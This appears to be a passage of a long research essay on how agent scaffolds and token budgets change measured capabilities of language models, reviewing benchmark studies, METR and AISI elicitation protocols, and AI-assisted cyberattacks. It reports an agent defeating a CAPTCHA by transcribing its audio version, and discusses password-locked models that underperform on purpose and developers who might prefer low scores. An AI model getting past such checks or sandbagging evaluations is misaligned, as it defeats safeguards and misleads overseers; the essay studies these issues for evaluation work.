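Leaderboards can also be misleading because most models appear on them in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified and at first attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds. But 93 of the 111 models had run in a single scaffold, so for most runs the data could not separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% (with a wide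 uncertainty interval of 2% to 39%) and the particular pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

A small share of the variation can still mean a large change for one model. Bulut measures ability in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, and the estimated standard deviation between scaffolds in the overlapping runs is about 0.92. Taken at face value, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise a model's chance of success on a task from 50% to about 72%. Scaffolds account for only 14% of the variation because these models differ from one another much more. For judging scaffold overhang, the possible change for a single model matters more than that share.

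The same improvement in log-odds would raise a 95% chance only to 98%. A model that has nearly mastered a benchmark therefore can't gain much on it from any scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Liu and Han tested in all three scaffolds, passed 93% to 95% of the tasks they compared from their larger set, whichever scaffold it used. That result is weak evidence of how much a scaffold would help it with tasks it usually fails.

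### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

On SWE-bench Verified, elaborate scaffolds have added less to newer models. Hu and colleagues compared leaderboard entries that used the same model with different scaffolds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, its lead was 5.5 points. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 to 4.1 points.

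A stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix, which explains part of the decline. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent failed 47.2% of the tasks, and OpenHands' lead equaled 29% of those failures. With Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent failed 35.1%, and the lead equaled 16% of those failures. So OpenHands helped less even after allowing for the smaller number of failures. For a third scaffold, listed only as "Tools" in the comparison, the lead barely changed as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, from 22% to 21%.

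The evidence for the older model is also hard to check. Bulut excluded the run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent because its published files were broken. The entry reports a success rate of 52.8%, but its task-by-task results list 89.8% of tasks as unsolved. The overall figure may well be correct, but every lead for that model depends on it.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell fairly smoothly across the Qwen models, from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode added little to DeepSeek-R1, more to the intermediate V3 and V3.1, and almost nothing to V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers suggest that a weak model cannot make use of a complex scaffold,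 while a strong one can solve many of the same problems without it.

The pattern was different on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild programs from scratch, and on GitTaskBench, where they use existing code repositories to do practical jobs. On a sample of 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models. On the full set of 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 7.4 points, from 45.1 to 52.5. That model gained only 0.6 points from the same scaffold on SWE-bench Pro.

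In the GAIA study, Starace predicted that the leading models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than weaker ones, and the prediction failed. Among the Claude models, it held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. If the faulty runs count as failures, Opus no longer has the largest gap, but its gap is still larger than Sonnet's.

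The strongest models also gained the most from fuller scaffolds on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks that Shi and colleagues selected from their larger collection. Moving from Terminus-2 to a fuller scaffold raised the share of tasks solved from 19.5% to 28.0% for GPT-5.5 (in Codex), from 15.9% to 20.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 (in Claude Code), and from 11.0% to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (in Gemini CLI). Of the six weaker models, three scored lower in the fuller scaffold, two scored the same and one scored slightly higher.

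This evidence is suggestive at best. The three leading models gained seven, four and two tasks, and each combination of model and scaffold was run only once. All six weaker models used Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, while the leading three used scaffolds from their own developers. Some of the apparent effect of model strength could therefore come from how well each model suits its scaffold.

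### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Shi and colleagues measured gains over Terminus-2, which gives an agent only a command line and has no built-in tools for images or the web. On Harbor-Index, the fuller scaffolds reduced the share of attempts that ran out of time from 42% to 26%. A strong model can gain a lot if the baseline scaffold lacks something the task needs. METR's baselines already suited its tasks, and METR had used whichever of its two scaffolds seemed to work better with each model, so Claude Code and Codex had less to improve.

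The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task. Fixing a reported bug usually follows a familiar routine and changes a few functions in a few files. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained recent models on this kind of work, so the models already follow the routine a scaffold would otherwise supply. Rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines of code, and the agent has to decide what to investigate. A strong model can use more of what a scaffold offers there. Even on bug fixing, the strongest Qwen model made 72 tool calls per task in OpenCode, compared with 40 for the weakest, in about the same number of steps.

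Some scaffolds help only if the model is good at the extra jobs they give it. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviews every proposed action and may replace it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 point higher with this scaffold than with an automatically optimized conventional one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 4 points higher, but the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 12 points lower. The Qwen reviewer replaced 66% of the actions it checked, and its changes did more harm than good.

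Very weak models can depend heavily on a scaffold that handles basic requirements. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on models small enough to run on a personal computer. With a 0.75-billion-parameter model, one scaffold produced every required file on eight of seventeen tasks, while two others did so on none.

These results suggest that a complex scaffold often helps most when a task is difficult for the model but not out of reach. A model that is too weak cannot use the scaffold, and one that is strong enough no longer needs it. The range of models that benefit most depends on the task, so stronger models can gain less from a scaffold on a benchmark of easy bugs but more on a benchmark of large programs. This explanation fits the DeepSeek results well, but no study here has tested it across many levels of difficulty. If it is right, shrinking gains on familiar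 benchmarks offer limited reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because evaluators are most concerned with tasks that a model cannot yet do reliably, where a better scaffold might still make a large difference.

### When the model and scaffold do not match

A scaffold can suit one strong model and not another, so model strength and task difficulty don't fully explain its effect. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in OpenHands but only 30% in Pi, a minimal scaffold with four tools. GPT-6 Astra did better in Pi, where it solved 60%, than in OpenHands, where it solved 49%. The study ran each task once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Claude solved 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in Pi.

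Small features of a scaffold can cause such mismatches. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of the run. GPT-6 Astra often avoids this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 runs of Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

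The largest gap between scaffolds comes from *When Agents Fail* (Zhang et al.), which ran every combination of model and scaffold four times. On LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over very long inputs, MiniMax M3 averaged 87.0% with Codex as the scaffold and 12.7% with Pi. With Codex, it beat GPT-5.5, which averaged 76.0%.

Such a mismatch may leave no obvious sign. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that unfolds over several days, Kimi K2.7 averaged 12.0 out of 100 in Codex, even though every run ended normally and produced something the grader could score. In OpenCode, only 88% of its runs did, but it averaged 70.4. An evaluator who chose between the scaffolds by checking for crashes and invalid submissions would therefore have picked the worse one.

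Which scaffold works better also depends on the model in scientific work. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 tasks based on real research. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points higher in Codex. Another AI model graded the results, which adds some uncertainty. The two top-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each ran in only one scaffold, so the comparison does not show whether their scores depend as much on the scaffold.

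Averages can hide these differences. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed banking rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over four models, scores differed by only 4.8 points between scaffolds. But one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. The scaffold had no detectable effect on one DeepSeek model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found a small average effect on safety benchmarks, but the scaffold changed one DeepSeek model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by as much as 47.5 points.

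Sometimes the scaffold changes whether a model keeps working on a task, as one case in *Finding the Right Fit* shows. GPT-6 Astra reached a website's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. In two scaffolds, the run ended there as a failure. A third scaffold automatically sent the agent a message to continue. After the second such message, the agent installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. An evaluator who saw only the first two runs could easily have concluded that the model could not pass the test.

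## What happens to a model's abilities in the months after release

Measuring scaffold overhang requires testing the same weights over time. In 2023 and 2024, several teams got much higher scores from models that had already been released. A 2026 study tested one fixed model with 35 successive releases of a scaffold and found higher costs but no clear improvement.

### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models, and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defense. In one group of tests, a model had to find a flaw in a small program and exploit it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1.

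That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reported that the same model, in a scaffold called Naptime, scored 0.71 with one attempt per task and 1.00 with ten. Naptime raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.01 to 0.40 with one attempt and to 0.96 with ten.

Meta had given the model the whole program and accepted only an answer, without reasoning. Naptime let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. Naptime also checked each answer automatically. Extra attempts alone explain little of the gain, since twenty tries with Meta's original prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20.

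Weaker models gained much less at first. With twenty attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26, which rose to 0.72 when the researchers added one sentence to the prompt explaining what the task required.

Naptime helped less in a second group of tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 in Naptime with twenty attempts, but part of that rise came from a better crash detector that Google had added to the test, and part from an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Google then removed the easy solution and used the new detector both with and without Naptime. On a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Naptime and 0.26 without it. With twenty attempts, it scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it on a single attempt.

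In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) used the first result to argue that a failed test gives only a lower bound on ability. They are right about that, but most of the jump from 0.05 to 0.71 was probably an elicitation gap rather than scaffold overhang. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use were well known when Meta ran its tests, and Google had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, so a more thorough evaluator could have found much of the gain then.

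Glazunov and Brand were also cautious about what the scores meant, because each test program was certain to contain a flaw and it was clear how the model's input would reach the program. In real security research, much of the work is finding where to look.

### GPT-4 on bug fixing and hacking contests

Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on many benchmarks have risen steadily with the same underlying model. SWE-bench is the best-known case. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published in August 2024, reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset, rose from 2.7% without an interactive scaffold to 18% in SWE-agent and then 28.3% in CodeR, which divides the work among several agents. The benchmark was less than a year old at the time, so the score had risen tenfold within months.

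Unlike the Naptime result, some of this looks like real overhang. The people who built SWE-agent and CodeR had to work out which commands suit a language model and how to divide up a repair, and neither system was available to an evaluator testing GPT-4 Turbo at its release in November 2023. Large differences persisted with later models. Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast agents' capabilities in 2025, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

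Scores also climbed on capture-the-flag contests, in which players search deliberately vulnerable systems for hidden strings of text. On InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level puzzles, Google DeepMind researchers reported a success rate of 29% in early 2024. Later that year, the paper introducing a hacking scaffold called EnIGMA reported 72%. In December, the nonprofit Palisade Research reached 95% with a plain agent design, ordinary tools and multiple attempts. The three teams used different models, so better scaffolds explain only part of the increase. Still, Palisade's result suggests that simple methods could have solved nearly all of these puzzles for some time before anyone showed it.

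### One model in 35 releases of a scaffold

These histories compare the best new scaffold with a weak early one, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary scaffold development keeps adding capability. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested this directly in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

The researchers first measured how fast scaffolds change. Five open-source coding scaffolds, including Codex and OpenHands, had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. They then chose Qwen Code, which Alibaba designed for its own Qwen models, and installed 35 successive releases from several months ending in early 2026.

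The researchers tested every release with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which they hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a ten-minute limit per task, for 3,500 runs in total.

The success rate stayed roughly level across releases, averaging 30.5% and ranging from 23% to about 39%. Its correlation with release order was 0.21, which is weak and not statistically significant. Version 0.0.14, one of the first few releases, solved 39% of the tasks. The paper concludes that success peaked early and never recovered, but it also reports 39.4% for the much later version 0.4.1.

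Some of the variation in scores between releases is due to chance. The two runs of a task disagreed 12.3% of the time, and at that rate the scores of 35 equally good releases would span roughly 10 percentage points. The observed scores spanned 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others. The noise could also have hidden a gradual improvement of a few points.

The rise in token use is much clearer. The first nine releases processed about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of more than 70%. The instructions and tool descriptions grew, making the starting prompt about 8% longer, and agents took 18% more turns. These two changes compound because the scaffold resends the whole history to the model at every turn. Failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, possibly because agents kept editing and retesting without getting closer to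 a fix.

A single scaffold release could have large effects. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 with rewritten search tools. Token use rose by 52%, while success stayed at 26%. Version 0.3.0 used more than twice as many tokens as the release before it, and success rose from 26% to 33%. Version 0.5.0 changed how the scaffold translated the model's tool requests, and success fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Chance could explain much of either seven-point change.

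Qwen Code's developers would not have noticed these effects from their more than 300 automated tests, because none measured how many tasks an agent solved or how many tokens it used. New features seemed to help somewhat, since releases with a larger share of them tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.44), again at a higher cost. Releases made up mainly of fixes did not show this improvement.

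For scaffold overhang, the best release so far matters more than the latest one, because users can keep running an old version. Qwen Code's best score reached about 39% within its first few tested releases, and the thirty or so releases that followed did not measurably improve on it. This fits METR's earlier finding that more work on a scaffold added little for a model already trained as an agent.

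A better scaffold for this model may still have been possible. Qwen Code's developers were building a product and did not measure its success on benchmarks, whereas an attacker could optimize for one kind of task. The ten-minute limit may have penalized later releases, which took more turns. The model was also fairly small, using only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and weaker models often cannot make use of a complex scaffold. In addition, 45 of the 50 tasks would take a human less than an hour, and some studies found larger scaffold effects on harder tasks.

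### Attacks with public scaffolds

Attackers have begun to use scaffolds that anyone can obtain. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined scaffolds written for authorized security testing with cheap, capable open models, or with other models that resellers provided illegally.

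The NCSC named six such scaffolds. The most prominent one, Artex, was made for defenders, but attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Barnett and Thiergart had pointed out that once attackers can download a model's weights, they are in essentially the same position as its evaluators. An evaluator with a good engineering team still has an advantage, but public scaffolds reduce it.

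The NCSC also found that these scaffolds worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But it found them exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and judged that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A capability threshold based on whether an agent can complete an attack would miss most of this change, because the attacks were already possible and the scaffolds made them cheaper to repeat.

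It is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from better scaffolds, because the models improved over the same period. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend.

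AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones, and Lawfare cites an evaluation that found the open model Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured security tasks in early 2026. An attacker who switched to a newer open model that autumn would have become more capable even with an unchanged scaffold. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* cited "the unrelenting progress of frontier AI models" as the reason that risks had changed for every organization.

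The number of attackers may have grown too, and investigators may have become better at recognizing AI-assisted attacks. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that officials had warned of a coming surge in early November, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. To separate the causes, researchers would have to test a year-old model with a current scaffold, and a current model with a year-old scaffold, against the same practice targets.

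### Other reasons a score can rise

Benchmark scores reported under the same model name can also rise because the test changed. With the same scaffold, Agentless, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a version from which OpenAI had removed faulty tasks. The score doubled because the test was cleaner, but if both figures were placed on one timeline, the increase could be mistaken for a gain from better scaffolding.

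Leaked answers are harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems and solutions have ended up in training data. A model with fixed weights cannot memorize anything new after release, so this problem mainly distorts comparisons between older and newer models. But a newer scaffold could help an agent find answers during the test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original setup gave the agent access to a project's full version history. The center removed that history and blocked access to GitHub, which hosts many of the projects. Without such precautions, gains from better search tools could be mistaken for gains in programming ability.

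Developers can also tune an agent to one benchmark without making it more capable elsewhere. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned to fix bugs using the SWE-agent scaffold. On a different task, writing a missing piece of a program, it beat the original model when both used SWE-agent, but not when both worked without a scaffold. The experiment concerned fine-tuning, but a scaffold could have the same weakness if developers adjusted its instructions to raise its SWE-bench score. Its gains would then overstate the overhang on other tasks.

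Larger token budgets can produce real gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that agents succeed more often at hacking tasks when evaluators let them use more tokens. If a later test uses both a new scaffold and a larger budget, the evaluator should also test the old scaffold with the larger budget. Otherwise the evaluator credits the new scaffold with gains from computation that was already available at release. A regulator may care about both effects, since falling prices let attackers buy more attempts with an unchanged model.

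A company that runs a model on its own computers can update it without telling users. Scaffolds can also update automatically, so someone who notices a change may not know whether the model or the scaffold caused it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that programmers who complained of worse results after a scaffold update usually blamed the model.

### The 2025 dispute over remaining overhang

By 2025, researchers disagreed about how much capability remained undiscovered in existing models. An essay on an online forum argued that AI companies were creating an overhang by moving on to the next model before anyone had properly explored the current one. The author pointed out that most of GPT-3's known abilities were unknown when it was released, and said that better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning would reveal more in current models too. If so, a model might be well past a capability threshold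 by the time a test showed it had reached it.

One critic guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed stable since GPT-4. The critic reasoned that companies now relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and should already bring out most of the abilities that are easy to reach. For messier tasks that are hard to grade, the critic proposed a cautious bound, which assumes that better elicitation could make a model as good at them as it is at the tasks it trained on. The critic conceded that huge amounts of computation might give a model the abilities of models six to twelve months ahead, though at an impractical price.

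Other critics argued from experience. One had watched models fail on unfamiliar code and thought the cause was shallow reasoning, which a scaffold could only partly fix. The same critic argued that a prompt written for one task can contain much of its author's expertise, so the model deserves less credit for the result. Another pointed to the small gains METR got from months of work, and to Claude Opus 4, which by the critic's figures solved 67% of SWE-bench Verified with only a command line and 74% with a fuller setup. To this critic, waiting six months for a new model seemed to help more than building a better scaffold.

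The author replied that if a critic can't think of an untapped ability, that is weak evidence that none exists. The author expected people to know much more about using today's models in three years, just as they had learned a great deal over the previous three. Another participant worried that current elicitation methods might work less and less well as models advance. The gap between the abilities evaluators elicit and those a model has could then widen gradually, with no obvious way for evaluators to notice.

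Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides had different tasks in mind. The critics relied mostly on programming, where companies have strong commercial reasons to elicit as much capability as they can, and the 35-release study broadly supports the critics on programming. Several participants thought companies had put much less effort into tasks such as running a small business or operating a computer through its screen. The first critic also conceded that more elicitation could plausibly make models considerably more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they appear. This concession matters a lot to regulators because companies have little reason to train models to perform well at the most dangerous tasks.

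One participant suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones with maximum elicitation. On bug fixing, models from 18 months earlier seem unable to. GPT-4 reached 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite with an elaborate scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet, released about a year and a half after GPT-4 Turbo, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as 100 lines of code. The two sets of problems differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

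But matching the newest model is too demanding a test for a capability assessment, because an old model can cross a threshold while still far behind newer ones.

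## How evaluators test a model with the strongest scaffold available

Evaluators can test only scaffolds that already exist, but they can look for the best one. Doing this well closes the elicitation gap and leaves only the scaffold overhang. METR's 2024 guidelines and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describe similar procedures, and both are provisional. METR had not yet run a full evaluation with its method and called its advice informed guesswork. AISI says norms for the more creative parts of the work, such as writing good prompts, are still developing.

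### Separate tasks for tuning and for the final score

A scaffold can score higher on the tasks evaluators tuned it on than on other tasks. METR therefore has evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks and take the final score from a separate test set.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks into three sets, a method AISI developed. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune the set-up on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the end. The network, a group of government bodies from ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union, considers tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The document leaves scaffold design to other guidance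 but says many of its practices also apply to agents.

With a benchmark of 100 tasks, this split leaves about 25 for the final score. If an agent solves about half of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%, which is too wide to place most models above or below a threshold. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with many tasks can reserve more of them for the final score. Under METR's example protocol, if the interval includes the threshold, evaluators must either repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes it or treat the model as having crossed it.

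Too much tuning can also lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability. When an agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, METR advises trying a less specialized version as well, in case the tuning has made the agent worse at unfamiliar tasks.

### A baseline agent and its failures

Evaluators start with a competent but ordinary agent. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of a task that exceeds its context window. METR also calls for basic fine-tuning in following instructions and using tools. AISI's checklist includes a baseline and a small pilot study, which researchers can compare with later versions.

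Evaluators can also use the baseline to detect a faulty set-up. If a new model follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor, it probably needs more preparation before the test can measure its capabilities. The international network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a company that hosts a model may serve a degraded version.

Next, evaluators read the transcripts of failed runs. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a success rate alone does not show how much the rate would rise with further engineering. Besides the "spurious" and "real" failures described earlier, METR classes some failures as "tradeoffs", meaning that fixing them would cause problems elsewhere. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but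 hurt on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

METR also describes two signs that a failure is spurious and caused by a model's habits. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct the mistake, and the model keeps erring in the same direction. For example, if an agent always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt may fix the problem. If it misjudges difficulty in both directions, METR would count that as a real failure.

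Evaluators then fix the most important failures on the development set, run the agent again and look for new ones. AISI has its researchers report changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. On the test set, evaluators may correct only spurious failures and tradeoffs they had already decided to correct, and all other failures count against the agent.

Some of METR's checks guard against a developer who would prefer a low score because it can spare them expensive safeguards. If the score drops after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. Failures on easy tasks also suggest poor elicitation. METR also proposes testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A thorough procedure should produce the same score with or without the password.

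### Budget curves

A test can also underestimate an agent by stopping it too soon. AISI runs agents with a range of token budgets and plots the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

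These differences can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the leading models succeed at least 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human up to roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and up to roughly 14 hours when given 50 million. If a rule set its threshold at 8 hours, the same models would fall below or above it depending on how many tokens the evaluator allowed. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also reports steady gains from larger token budgets, with no plateau, on two simulated networks that agents had to attack in many steps.

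Other tasks benefit less. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in one simple scaffold that summarized long histories and let agents submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual level.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
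| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (bug fixing) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks already had large budgets, which partly explains their small gains. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

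McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the last doubling of tokens raises it by less than about 0.3 points, which is a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By this standard, none of the ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks had leveled off at 50 million tokens.

A flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit, poor handling of long histories or too few chances to revise an answer can each flatten it. An evaluator therefore has to try other scaffolds as well as larger budgets.

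### When to stop, and what the work costs

METR lets evaluators stop once they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and dealt with all other major types. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after addressing the five most important causes of failure. A third party can then read the test transcripts and check that each failed run has an explanation that justifies counting it as a failure.

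This rule limits the work, but it measures evaluators' effort rather than how much improvement remains. An evaluator who defines the types narrowly could get through five quickly. METR's *Resources* also acknowledges that some fixable limitations may never show up as distinct failures. AISI is developing a more direct rule for token budgets, under which evaluators would check whether a larger budget still lets the model solve harder tasks.

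Evaluators sometimes run out of time before they can apply such a rule. METR had about ten days to work on the scaffold for OpenAI's o1. A little work had already produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Computation can be a modest part of that budget when tasks are short. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model in one scaffold. Reading and correcting failed runs also takes a lot of labor.

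Long tasks are much more expensive to test. METR recommends allowing an agent at least twice the cost of paying a human to do the same work. For a 32-hour task at an assumed $100 an hour, that is at least $6,400 per run. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to human working time, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for a week-long one. A low budget therefore saves the most money on the longest tasks, but it also underestimates the model's ability most on those tasks.

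Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what a profit-seeking criminal would spend, but a government might pay far more for one success against an important target.

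### How far published evaluations fall short

Many academic papers test models that are well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers, nearly all published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. An AI model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers where it was available. Only 18.4% of those 4,766 stated when the tests were run. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

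The auditors measured the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. At the time of testing, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading public model, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year.

These figures cover 12,668 papers from the larger set, and the auditors had to estimate the test date for most of them. If they estimated too late a date, they compared the tested model with newer rivals and exaggerated the lag. The median gap was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and whose model had a score on the index. That figure is more reliable for those papers, but researchers who record dates may also choose models more carefully.

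Tests can underestimate capability for reasons other than an old model, and the audit illustrates how small shortfalls could combine. If nine features of a test, such as the model, the tools and the scaffold, each preserve 90% of the attainable performance and their effects multiply, only 39% of that performance remains. This is a simplification because real effects overlap.

About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A legislator could easily read that AI fails at some task when the researchers had tested a weak model with no tools. The auditors did not rerun any tests, so nobody knows how many of these conclusions a better set-up would overturn. Academic papers also differ from pre-release safety tests, where the testers usually have the newest model because they work for or with its developer.

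### Whose scaffold counts as the strongest

A regulator that requires a test with the strongest scaffold has to define "strongest". The best public scaffold is the easiest standard to verify, because an outsider can download the same software and repeat the test. But the best scaffold differs between models and tasks, so an evaluator would have to try several, and even a serious search can miss a stronger one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

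A developer may have unpublished scaffolds that are better than the public ones. METR expects this and asks developers to test whichever combination of model version and scaffold scores highest. An outside evaluator would depend on the developer to share its best scaffolds. On some benchmarks, developers' own scaffolds score lower than public ones, so a rule requiring tests with the strongest scaffold would need to cover both kinds.

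A regulator could instead ask what a particular attacker could build with a stated budget. AISI notes that attackers differ in how well they can elicit a model's abilities, how much they know about the subject and how much computation they can afford. This standard is closest to the actual risk, but someone has to decide which attacker to plan for. The budget also has to be revised regularly, because the same money buys more tokens as prices fall.

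### An attacker with $36

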